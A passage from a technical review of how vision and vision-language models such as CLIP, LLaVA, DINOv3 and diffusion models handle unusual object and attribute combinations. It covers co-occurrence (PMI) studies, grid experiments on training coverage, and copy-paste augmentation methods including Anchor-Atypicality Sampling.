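Qu and Xie did measure pairs. They chose 200,000 word pairs from the vocabulary of the LAION-400M captions, each combining an ImageNet category with a word that was not one. The pairs covered a wide range of PMI, the co-occurrence score. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, and the image generator Flux.1-dev produced a picture from it. Qu and Xie then tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet category. CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a cable wrapped around a music speaker, but it labelled a picture of butter melting on a music speaker as "joystick".

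On this test set, called GenPairs, a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate for the top 5% of pairs by PMI than for the bottom 5%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation that high must be for averages over many images, because CLIP's answer to any one image is either right or wrong. If accuracy rises evenly with PMI, a 14-point difference between the extremes implies a correlation of only about 0.1 for single images, so PMI is a weak predictor of whether CLIP will recognise the speaker in a particular picture.

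In a second experiment, Qu and Xie pasted a small generated object onto ImageNet photographs at a random position. The correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.75, and accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely accompanied the target in captions. This result is less regular than that of the first experiment, but it is more convincing in one respect, because the target comes from a real photograph and so a badly drawn target cannot explain the errors.

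Increasing model size barely narrowed the gap on GenPairs. Across four sizes of CLIP, all trained on LAION-400M, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model and 13.4 for the largest. Gairola and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models, but size alone did not close them.

### From CLIP to LLaVA

Many language models that accept images process them with a CLIP encoder, so they could inherit its weaknesses. Qu and Xie tested this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type. They trained one version on top of an encoder pretrained on LAION-400M, and scored each test question by the average PMI of all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer.

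On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, accuracy was 15 points higher for the questions with the highest PMI than for those with the lowest. The gap was also 15 points on open-ended questions from VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, but only 4 points on its yes-or-no questions. The published LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's encoder, had gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on the open-ended questions, even though the PMI scores came from LAION captions. Web collections probably share many common and rare pairs. Replacing the smallest LAION-trained encoder with the largest reduced the gap from 16.1 to 15.3 points on TextVQA and from 15.8 to 14.0 on the open-ended questions.

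These results are weaker evidence about vision than GenPairs, because nobody varied the objects in the pictures. Questions with unusual words or answers may be harder for other reasons, and the language model may have learned the same associations from text alone.

Qu and Xie also found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly occur together, and they interpret this as a bias. But they only used questions whose correct answer was "yes", so they would see the same pattern if LLaVA were better at recognising familiar pairs. Measuring how often LLaVA wrongly answers "yes" would distinguish the two explanations.

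### How both results can hold

The disagreement must come from the tests rather than the models, since both groups tested a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Neither group ran the other's test, so the explanations below are inferred from the two test designs.

The most important difference is probably how the studies define an unusual combination. If two objects each occur in 10,000 of LAION's 400 million images, chance predicts that they will appear together in 10,000 × 10,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.25 images. If they never do, Wiedemer and colleagues count the pair as a new combination, although a count of zero doesn't show that the objects appear together less often than chance predicts. It would be much stronger evidence of that if each object occurred in hundreds of thousands of images. Qu and Xie give their lowest scores to pairs of common words that appear together much less often than expected.

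Many test photographs also contain more than two objects. A picture of a man, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a bicycle is a new combination if no training image had all five, even if every pair among them is common. CLIP could have learned from dogs with frisbees and men on benches, so success on such a picture does not show that it can handle an unfamiliar pair. Wiedemer and colleagues mention counting pairs as a possible next step.

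Incomplete captions add to the problem, because an object the caption leaves out is counted as absent, even though the image encoder processed its pixels. Wiedemer and colleagues say this is why 89% to 98% of the photographs in their caption search count as new. Some of these combinations were probably in the training images. Qu and Xie also rely on captions, but random errors in their PMI scores would weaken a correlation and could not easily create one.

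The tasks also differ in whether the text names both objects. A search for "a giraffe next to a toaster" does, so each object helps to find the picture, and the rarity of the pair may even help because few other photographs match it. In zero-shot classification, the prompts name only possible targets, and the other object can pull the image's vector towards a wrong target. Two studies of CLIP's internals fit this account. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) presents activation maps which suggest that CLIP encodes the most prominent object together with its context. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found that the encoder loses information about objects away from the centre when it condenses the image into a single vector.

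A model can also find the right photograph without identifying which properties belong to which object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) describes CLIP as good at recognising single concepts, such as "red" and "square", but poor at matching images with text that specifies which concepts belong to the same object. A model with this weakness can still have high recall if few of the other photographs combine the same concepts differently.

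Wiedemer and colleagues accepted any match in the top ten, but this matters less because they saw similar trends when they counted only the top five or the first result.

Badly drawn pictures of odd pairs may account for part of the gap on GenPairs, although Qu and Xie judged the pictures realistic. The captions can also differ in style. The picture of the buttered speaker was generated from a caption that included "a surreal and whimsical scene", and CLIP may have more trouble with surreal pictures whatever they contain. These flaws cannot explain the drop on real photographs with pasted objects or the gaps on unedited COCO photographs.

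Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, show that changing the task is not enough to remove the effect. They tested a model trained on narrated first-person videos, which had to find kitchen clips from descriptions of actions such as "cut onion". Its mean average precision, which measures how high the right clips rank, was 24.30 for verb-noun pairs that occurred in training. It was 14.92 when the verb and noun had occurred only separately, about the same as when one of them had never occurred (14.98).

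Guo and Wray also included the frequency of the pair, which Wiedemer and colleagues left out. Among pairs that occurred in training, the separate frequencies of the verb and the noun explained 1.8% of the variation in this measure, and adding the frequency of the pair raised that share to 9.4%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and rarely filmed actions may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The study also tested actions paired with objects, not two objects side by side, so it does not directly refute Wiedemer and colleagues.

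In a further test, a small trained network adjusted each caption's score according to how often its words and their pairing occurred in training. When the model searched for captions, the adjustment raised average precision from 33.94 to 34.97 on familiar pairs and lowered it from 26.14 to 24.51 on new ones. The overall score improved because about nine in ten queries were familiar pairs.

### Controlling the training mixture

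The studies of finished models can only relate the models' errors to training data that someone else collected. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models from scratch on data mixtures they chose themselves. Each combination pairs a kind of object with a style of picture. For example, a model might learn from photographs of cats and dogs and from sketches of cats, then have to recognise a sketch of a dog.

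The researchers held out 15 of 345 object classes, including lions, pizzas and traffic lights, and tested the models on sketches of them. Every training set contained photographs of all the classes, and the sets were similar in size.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, all classes | 30.1% |
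| Four other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

Variety of style helped much more than exposure to sketches. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy by almost 11 points, even though none of them were in the test style. Adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not help and may have slightly lowered accuracy.

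Kempf and colleagues suspected that if all the sketches in training show one of 330 classes, the model learns to treat the sketch style itself as evidence for those classes and against the 15 that appear only in other styles. When they replaced the sketches with ones of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The new accuracy is about 70% of the way from that of the photographs-only model to that of the model trained on sketches of every class. A model can thus choose a wrong label over the right one because the wrong one appeared more often in the same style, much as subjects more common on beaches were chosen over the cow.

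The method failed on Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles. The model with the most varied training recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of those from the held-out classes. Training with captions that never mentioned the style brought the final vectors for doodles closer to those for other pictures, yet accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%. In the layers before the final vector, doodles shared fewer important neurons with the other styles. Kempf and colleagues infer that the network processes doodles largely separately, so what it learned about lions from photographs does not help it recognise doodles of lions.

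Varied styles also helped with two other image encoders, a different training loss and, in most comparisons, two larger base collections. The finding that some sketches are no better than none held less consistently. With CC-12M, the largest collection, models trained on some classes in the test style did slightly better than models trained on none in that style. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clip-art images already in CC-12M, which may have included some of the held-out combinations.

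## How many combinations a network must see in training

An engineer can enlarge a training set by collecting more images of the combinations it already contains, such as cows on grass, or by adding combinations it lacks, such as cows on beaches. Large web collections differ from small ones in both respects, so comparing models trained on them can't show which kind of growth matters. Experiments on small grids can separate the two effects because the researchers set the number of images and the number of combinations independently.

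### The (n, k) design

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh built such grids for *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They take two concepts, such as digit and colour, with *n* values each. Every value appears in training with exactly *k* values of the other concept (*k* here counts partners, not concepts), and the remaining combinations form the test set. If the values are numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, value *i* of the first concept appears with these values of the second:

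$$i,\; i+1,\; \dots,\; i+k-1 \pmod n$$

The numbering wraps around, so the last value has as many partners as the first. There are *nk* training combinations and *n*(*n* − *k*) held-out ones, and coverage is *k*/*n*. Every digit and every colour is equally common in training, so a network can't fail on a held-out combination just because one of its parts was rare.

Each combination appears in many images, which differ in ways the labels don't record, such as position and rotation. For example, eight training combinations, each shown in eight positions and twelve rotations, give 768 different images.

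Most of the experiments use a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch with one linear classifier per concept. The images show coloured handwritten digits, simple shapes or rendered animals. To give the networks every chance to succeed, the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on the held-out combinations. An engineer without test labels couldn't do that, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be in practice.

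### Three digits in three colours

The smallest informative grid has *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, which gives six training combinations and three held-out ones. The networks were almost perfect on the training combinations, but their accuracy for handwritten digits fell by about 78 points on the held-out ones. Accuracy fell much less, by 3 to 17 points, for at least one concept in each dataset.

A fall of 78 points leaves the digit classifier at about 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The combinations missing from the grid may explain this. If red appears with 0 and 1 but never with 2, then red is evidence against 2, and a network that uses this evidence will avoid the right answer when it is shown a red 2. The beach was evidence against the cow in the same way.

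### More images of the same combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested whether more data would help by training networks on up to four times as many images, reaching 30,000 for the coloured digits and 120,000 for some of the simple shapes. Accuracy on held-out combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones.

This run is a poor test of scale, however, because it used *k* = 1. If every 0 is red, every 1 green and every 2 blue, a network that uses only colour gets every digit label right. Nothing in the data separates digit from colour, and more images of the same three combinations would not change that.

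The paper's appendices contain better evidence, but not much. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, the researchers repeated the test with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, and more images still did not improve accuracy on new combinations. They also trained a vision transformer on abstract shapes with 13 of 14 partners per value. Its accuracy on held-out combinations was 66.0% with 60,000 images and 57.3% with 120,000. That is only one comparison, and the transformer was already well behind the ResNet-50, which reached 80.1%.

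In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. There were four shapes and eight colours, and the models trained on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. When the total number of images was fixed, training on more combinations led to higher accuracy on the held-out ones, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain.

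Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, tested models that answer questions about rendered scenes of coloured blocks. They chose 29 pairs of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", and for each pair built a training set with no image or question containing it. They compared accuracy on questions about the missing pair with accuracy on ordinary questions. The table gives the difference in points for LXMERT, a transformer trained without its usual image-and-text pretraining.

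| Properties in the missing pair | Possible combinations | 25,000 questions | 200,000 questions | 560,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | -2.4 | -12.0 | -13.8 |
| Shape with size or material | 6 | -0.5 | -8.5 | -9.3 |
| Colour with size or material | 16 | -0.1 | -2.6 | -1.8 |
| Colour and shape | 24 | +0.3 | -1.4 | -0.7 |

The gaps in the 25,000 column are small, but the model got only about half of all questions right. The gaps barely changed between 200,000 and 560,000 questions. The number of training steps was the same for every set size, so larger sets did not mean longer training.

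But these results suggest that more images of the same combinations improve accuracy on new combinations without closing the gap between familiar and new ones. For the missing rubber cylinder, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.1% as the training set grew from 200,000 to 560,000 questions, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 89.8% to 96.3%.

### Three phases as coverage rises

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also varied coverage, training a separate network at each level, and examined the networks' features. They describe three phases, which refer to changes across levels of coverage, not to stages in the training of one network.

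They measured accuracy on held-out combinations and the accuracy of a linear probe trained on images of all combinations, including the held-out ones. They also measured how closely a network's features match a sum of one vector per concept value, such as a vector for "red" plus a vector for "7". They express this fit as *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Coverage | Probe trained on all combinations | Accuracy on held-out combinations | Structure of the features |
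|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Concepts mixed together |
| About 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Partly additive |
| Above about 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | *R*² above 0.8 |

The boundaries are rough. The paper's own summary starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%.

In the middle phase, the features contain enough information to identify both concepts, but a classifier trained only on the familiar combinations gets 20% to 40% of the new ones wrong. Gairola and colleagues saw a similar effect with DINOv3, where retraining only the probe removed most of the typicality gap. Accuracy and additive structure rise together in these experiments, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. The paper does prove that seeing each value with two partners is enough if the features are perfectly additive and the value vectors are sufficiently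 independent.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* reports the same trend with different models. For every encoder tested, less varied training data raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones.

### Share of the grid or number of partners

Those experiments held the number of values (*n*) fixed, so coverage and the number of partners (*k*) rose together. They therefore do not establish that a network needs 75% of all combinations, a share that would be impossible to collect for the real world. When Uselis, Dittadi and Oh instead kept *k* fixed and raised *n*, accuracy on new combinations improved, even though coverage fell.

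Sethi and colleagues separated the two further by varying the numbers of shapes and colours while using about 15,000 training images each time. They counted a prediction as correct only if both the shape and the colour were right.

| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Colours per shape | Training combinations | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 8 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 16 | 42.0% |
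| 4 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 16 | 59.1% |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 16 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 32 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 32 | 100% |
| Six other settings | 50% or 75% | 6 to 12 | 24 to 96 | 100% |

At 25% coverage, accuracy ranges from 38% to 100%, so coverage alone is a poor guide. Sethi and colleagues emphasise the number of colours per shape, because accuracy was perfect in every setting with six or more. The total number of combinations fits the results at least as well, since accuracy was perfect in every setting with 24 or more and imperfect in every setting with 16 or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that twelve settings are too few to tell these explanations apart. Five of the settings were also trained only once, and in the first row the standard deviation over three runs was as large as the average.

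The number needed can be lower than six. In a separate experiment with different training settings, models that saw 11 of the 32 combinations, fewer than three colours per shape, drew the right shape 93% of the time and the right colour 95%.

The question-answering results suggest why additional values help. When rubber cylinders are missing from training, every cylinder is metal, and only cubes and spheres appear in both materials. When cyan rubber objects are missing, every cyan object is metal, but seven other colours appear in both materials. After training on 560,000 questions, LXMERT lost 11 points on rubber cylinders and almost nothing on cyan rubber objects. A network may learn to treat an attribute as separate from material when seven of its values appear in both materials, but not when only two do.

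In the original 29 pairs, though, the most varied combinations always involved colour, which might simply be easier than shape. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran a control using only colour and shape, training the model on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations. The gap was again larger with fewer combinations. The control does not rule out help from LXMERT's pretrained object detector, which may already separate colour from shape.

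A related idea is to measure how much one property reveals about the other. In an (*n*, *k*) grid, every training combination occurs *n*/*k* times as often as chance predicts, so its PMI is log₂(*n*/*k*). The average PMI over the training images is called mutual information. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives a normalised score:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{\log (n/k)}{\log n}$$

The score is 1 when *k* = 1, where colour identifies the digit, and 0 when every combination is present. del Río, Florea and Hurtado (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, found that the score strongly predicts how well a model of images and text handles new combinations. They also found that giving properties more possible values raised accuracy by up to 89 points. The score can't be the whole explanation, though. Going from four values to ten with *k*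 = 2 raises it from 0.50 to 0.70, which should make the task harder, but adding values at a fixed *k* made the task easier for the ResNet-50.

### Size and shape

Some pairs of attributes remain difficult even when training covers most of their combinations. When Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models on 75% of the combinations of size and shape, the models drew held-out combinations with the right shape 94% of the time but the right size only 72% of the time. At 25% coverage, the figures were 34% for shape and 26% for size.

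This is probably because the same size value gives a different area for each shape. The models receive size as a radius in pixels. At a radius of 10, the circle in these images covers about 314 pixels, the square 400, the diamond 200 and the triangle 173. Red looks much the same on a square as on a triangle, but a model that has learned how a square of radius 10 looks still has to learn how a triangle of radius 10 looks.

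This result is less dramatic than it looks, partly because two thirds of the size errors were triangles of radius 12 drawn about 8% too large, and the test allowed an error of only about 5%. The grid also had only five training sizes, so at 75% coverage each shape appeared with fewer than four of them. Combinations of colour and shape were not always reliable with four partners either. An experiment would need to give each shape as many sizes as colours to show that size and shape are inherently harder to combine than colour and shape.

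### Probes on frozen DINO and CLIP features

A pretrained encoder has already processed millions of images, so it might need fewer combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh froze several encoders and trained probes on their features, using only some of the combinations in a set of abstract shapes. Each cell shows accuracy on the held-out combinations, first for a linear probe and then for a small network with two hidden layers.

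| Frozen encoder | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| DINO ViT-Large | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Across the datasets, the frozen pretrained encoders beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but their accuracy still depended heavily on how many combinations the training data covered. Because the encoders were frozen, the extra combinations could have improved only the probe.

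A program draws these shapes by connecting random points, so the web photographs used to train CLIP probably contained few like them. Colours, digits, orientations and backgrounds were easier. The better of CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% on each of these when the researchers assumed additive features and estimated one vector per value from combinations with just two partners. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on properties related to shape. An engineer who adds a classifier to a frozen encoder may therefore need few combinations for colour and many for shape.

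### Gaps in LAION-400M

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also recorded which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M and found that most of the possible pairs did not occur. They give "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as examples of plausible combinations that are rare or missing.

These gaps don't show that web-trained models are in the lowest of the three phases. CLIP's results on unfamiliar pairs such as "straw bathtub" were far above chance. Some pairs, such as "electric cheese", would be missing from any collection because people have little reason to photograph them. And an adjective that occurs with 500 of 10,000 nouns has a coverage of only 5% but 500 partners, far more than the six that sufficed for shapes and colours. None of the grids described here has more than 60 values per concept, so they don't show whether coverage or the number of partners matters at web scale.

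Web images are also spread far less evenly across combinations than the images in the grids. In the diffusion experiments with a fixed number of images, every training combination had at least 208. On the web, an adjective may have a million images with the noun it most often accompanies and only one with another noun, but both pairs count as filled cells in a grid that records only whether a pair occurs.

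A web collection gains some new combinations as it grows, unlike the training sets in the experiments that added images of the same combinations. If a particular pair appears once in every ten billion images, a random collection of 400 million has about a 4% chance of containing it, and one of two billion has about an 18% chance. Most of the additional 1.6 billion images would show combinations that the smaller collection already contained many times.

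## Adding rare combinations to the training images

Collecting more photographs at random adds rare combinations slowly. Researchers have therefore tried to get models to learn more from the few unusual photographs available, or to create new ones by cutting objects out of one photograph and pasting them into another.

### Learning from the few exceptions

COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels for backgrounds such as grass and road, has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) looked for a way for a classifier to learn from the 29 images without losing what it learns from the others. They first trained an ordinary classifier and picked the 20 categories whose scores depended most on whether a particular other category was also in the image.

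They then split the features that enter the classification layer into two random halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the program replaces the second half with its recent average and leaves the weights attached to it unchanged, so only the first half can learn to recognise skis from that image. Both halves learn as usual from all other images, and the finished network always uses both. Images that show an object without its usual companion also count for more in training. For skis, the factor is the square root of 2,209/29, or about 8.7.

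| Training method | Average precision without the usual partner | With the usual partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Delete images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Give exceptions ten times the weight | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Simple reweighting did best on the exceptions but lowered performance on ordinary images by 5.4 points. Splitting the features helped almost as much on the exceptions, with a drop of only 0.2 points on ordinary images. About half of its total improvement over the 20 categories came from skis, which improved by 24.2 points, and skateboards, which improved by 19.5.

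A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), confirmed that the method reduces dependence on context but could not fully reproduce the original numbers. It also found that reducing this dependence often lowered accuracy on other categories, whereas Singh and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.2 points.

The method needs at least a few exceptions to learn from, and its exceptions are objects without their usual partner. These may not prepare a network for objects in unusual pairs, such as a cow next to a toilet. Gairola and colleagues tested a similar approach. They took the 35,858 COCO training images that show exactly two categories, erased one of the two from each, and fine-tuned DINOv3 on the edited images. The typicality gap fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points on STRANGE-Bench, their set of generated scenes, and rose from 4.8 to 5.2 on COCO photographs.

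### Copy-paste augmentation

Pasting can supply the strange partners directly. It is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images to give a network more variety. Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Pick two training images at random, then resize and flip each at random.
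2. Choose a random subset of the objects in the first image and cut them out along their annotated outlines.
3. Paste them onto the second image.
4. Correct the labels by removing objects that are now completely hidden and trimming the outlines and boxes of those that are partly hidden.

If *α* is 1 inside the outlines of the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

$$I_{\text{new}} = \alpha I_1 + (1-\alpha) I_2$$

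Ghiasi and colleagues used copy-paste to get more out of annotations, which are slow to make. Outlining 1,000 objects in COCO took 22 hours of work. Across seven models, copy-paste raised average precision for boxes by a mean of 1.3 points. Some earlier methods had chosen positions for the pasted objects to suit the surroundings, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that random positions worked well. As a side effect, their method could produce rare combinations, such as giraffes next to soccer players.

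*X-Paste* (2022) extends the idea to objects made by an image generator. It was also designed to improve general accuracy. It raised precision by 6.5 points on the rare categories of LVIS, a dataset with about 1,200 categories.

Such methods only partly preserve the natural pattern of co-occurrence, although Gairola and colleagues argue that choosing objects without regard to what is already in the image preserves it. In the invented dataset from the first section, 90 of the 200 toaster images also show a microwave and 6 show a car. Suppose each toaster image receives all the objects from one random image. Because 12% of all images contain a car and 1.5% contain a microwave, about 29 toaster images would then show a car and 92 would show a microwave. Next to toasters, microwaves would go from being 15 times as common as cars to about 3 times as common.

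Random pasting therefore weakens the usual associations, but inefficiently. The program pastes cars next to toasters mainly because cars are common, while it would paste a hair dryer there in only 0.15% of cases. Choosing every category equally often corrects this, but the program then pastes microwaves next to toasters as often as it pastes giraffes there, even though microwaves and toasters already often appear together.

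### Weighting the unusual partners

Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, or AAS, is a rule by Gairola and colleagues that favours unusual partners. The category of the largest object in an image becomes the anchor, *a*. The program then draws each object to paste from category *j* with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta A(a,j)}, \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

The atypicality *A* runs from 0 for two things that only occur together to 1 for a pair that never does. The number *β* sets how strongly the rule favours unusual partners; at zero, all categories are equally likely. The researchers used 3.5, which gives these weights for the toaster:

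| Partner | NPMI with the toaster | Atypicality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.485 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Car | -0.14 | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Anything that never occurs with a toaster | none | 1 | 33.1 |

The program is three times as likely to paste a car as a microwave, and 13 times as likely to paste an object from a given absent category as to paste a microwave. Many of the pasted objects therefore come from absent categories. The average COCO category has about 12 absent partners out of 79. If the other 67 occurred with it exactly as often as chance predicts, those 12 would supply about half of the pasted objects, compared with 15% if all categories were sampled equally.

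Most of the category pairs that never appear together in COCO's training images are not missing by chance just because the individual categories are rare. If categories occurred independently, 85% of these pairs would each be expected in at least ten training images.

Training the models that the paper labels "AAS" involves more than this sampling rule. Gairola and colleagues first train a network with ordinary copy-paste or X-Paste. They then return to a version saved after epoch 8 of 12 or 13 for the detectors, and after epoch 5 of 10 for DINOv3. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) They repeat the remaining epochs with 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations added to COCO. The program pastes up to about 20 objects per image according to the sampling weights above, though for the detectors it pastes only onto the generated scenes. Finally, the researchers average each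 weight of the new network with the corresponding weight of the original one.

### How much the rule adds to ordinary pasting

The table shows F1 for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier and AP for the Co-DINO detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The last column is the score on generated scenes built from object pairs that never, or in some cases rarely, occur together in COCO.

| Model and training | COCO, typical | COCO, atypical | COCO gap | Never-co-occurring scenes |
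|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3, Mosaic | 71.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 70.6 |
| DINOv3, copy-paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 86.5 |
| DINOv3, copy-paste + AAS | 79.0 | 75.0 | 4.0 | 89.5 |
| DINOv3, X-Paste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 95.0 |
| DINOv3, X-Paste + AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 96.1 |
| Co-DINO, standard | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| Co-DINO, Mosaic | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 | 69.3 |
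| Co-DINO, copy-paste | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 | 87.5 |
| Co-DINO, copy-paste + AAS | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 90.1 |
| Co-DINO, X-Paste | 52.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 90.4 |
| Co-DINO, X-Paste + AAS | 52.1 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 92.1 |

Nearly all of DINOv3's improvement over standard training with X-Paste and AAS comes from pasting. X-Paste alone cuts the gap on COCO photographs from 5.5 to 4.1 points and raises the score on scenes of objects that never co-occur from 62.6 to 95.0. Adding AAS brings the gap to 3.9 points and the score to 96.1.

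The remaining difference on photographs looks like noise when training is repeated. Over four runs each, the COCO gap averaged 4.2 points with X-Paste and 4.1 with AAS added. The advantage on scenes of objects that never co-occur held up better, with scores of 95.1 for X-Paste and 96.1 with AAS added. The standard deviation across the AAS runs was about 0.2.

Co-DINO's COCO gap narrowed only from 9.2 to 8.5 points in the best case, with the detector gaining 1.5 points on atypical photographs and 0.8 on typical ones. Grounding DINO's COCO gap was 6.3 points before fine-tuning, 5.6 after X-Paste and 6.0 with AAS added.

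Only one experiment tests the sampling rule without the generated scenes and weight averaging. With a linear probe trained on frozen DINOv3, switching from equal sampling to AAS lowered the average gap on STRANGE-Bench from 8.1 to 6.0 points and left the COCO gap at 5.9. Each figure comes from a single run.

Pasting helped even less on photographs from Objects365. When Gairola and colleagues defined typical partners by that dataset's own co-occurrence counts, the fine-tuned DINOv3 had a gap of 7.9 points with standard training, 7.8 with X-Paste and 7.7 with AAS added. On STRANGE-Bench, by contrast, X-Paste had removed an average gap of 22.2 points. One possible reason is that training with strange partners doesn't make small or partly hidden objects easier to recognize. Another is that pasting mainly helps with images that look artificial.

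### Why Mosaic's smaller gap is no success

Mosaic, an augmentation that joins four training images in a two-by-two grid, gave Co-DINO a gap of 6.4 points between its precision on typical and atypical COCO photographs, the smallest of any method tested. But the gap narrowed because precision fell more on typical photographs (7.1 points) than on atypical ones (4.3 points).

The same thing happened with DINOv3 on STRANGE-Bench. Its average gap between typical and atypical scenes fell from 22.2 to 6.7 points, mostly because the score on typical scenes fell from 89.7 to 74.7. The score on atypical scenes rose only from 67.5 to 68.0. On images of a single object against a natural background, F1 dropped from 91.3 to 57.8. One likely reason is that a network trained on grids of four photographs rarely sees an image with just one object.

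Gairola and colleagues therefore count a method as successful only if it improves the atypical score without lowering the typical or overall score. X-Paste meets this standard for DINOv3. For Co-DINO, it meets the standard on the generated scenes but not on COCO photographs, where it lowers both scores by about a point.

### Training scenes from the benchmark's own generator

None of the 7,805 scenes added in the AAS stage are in STRANGE-Bench, but they come from the same pipeline. A network might therefore score better because it has learned that generator's style or its way of drawing particular objects. Gairola and colleagues report several checks for this in an appendix.

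The added scenes use only 40 of COCO's 80 categories, so the researchers tested the networks on 3,234 benchmark scenes containing only the other 40. Adding AAS to X-Paste still raised the never-co-occurring score, from 95.3 to 95.9 for DINOv3 and from 89.7 to 92.7 for Co-DINO. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on having seen the tested categories in the added scenes. It could still come from the general style of the images, which is the same for all categories.

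To test for dependence on one generator, they used the scenes re-rendered with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of Large. In a smaller training set-up, AAS raised Co-DINO's never-co-occurring score on the new images from 88.0 to 89.2 when added to X-Paste, and from 83.6 to 86.9 when added to copy-paste. This is some evidence against such dependence, but the two generators are closely related and the scores come from only 136 scenes.

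The researchers also replaced COCO's co-occurrence counts with those from Objects365 throughout the AAS stage, and no result changed by more than 0.3 points. But the two sources allowed mostly the same training pairs. COCO allowed 603 and Objects365 allowed 562, with 542 in common.

These checks compare AAS with ordinary pasting, so they are less informative about the larger improvement from standard training to X-Paste. That improvement may have the same problem, because many of the objects X-Paste pastes come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Plain copy-paste is a cleaner comparison because it uses only real objects cut from COCO. It raised DINOv3's never-co-occurring score from 62.6 to 86.5, so most of the improvement doesn't require generated training images.

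### Fine-tuning CLIP on pasted objects

Qu and Xie tried a similar remedy on CLIP, but it worked much less well on images CLIP hadn't trained on. They started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and fine-tuned the whole network for ten epochs to classify ImageNet photographs. They pasted objects into the photographs as in their earlier test, each at most 10% of the photograph's size.

On new pasted images, the accuracy gap between the pairs with the highest and lowest PMI fell to 1 point, from 10 for CLIP without fine-tuning. Some of that reduction may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from the pasted objects, because the model with the 10-point gap had neither. The researchers did compare fine-tuning with and without pasted objects on GenPairs, their fully generated scenes, and the relationship between PMI and accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

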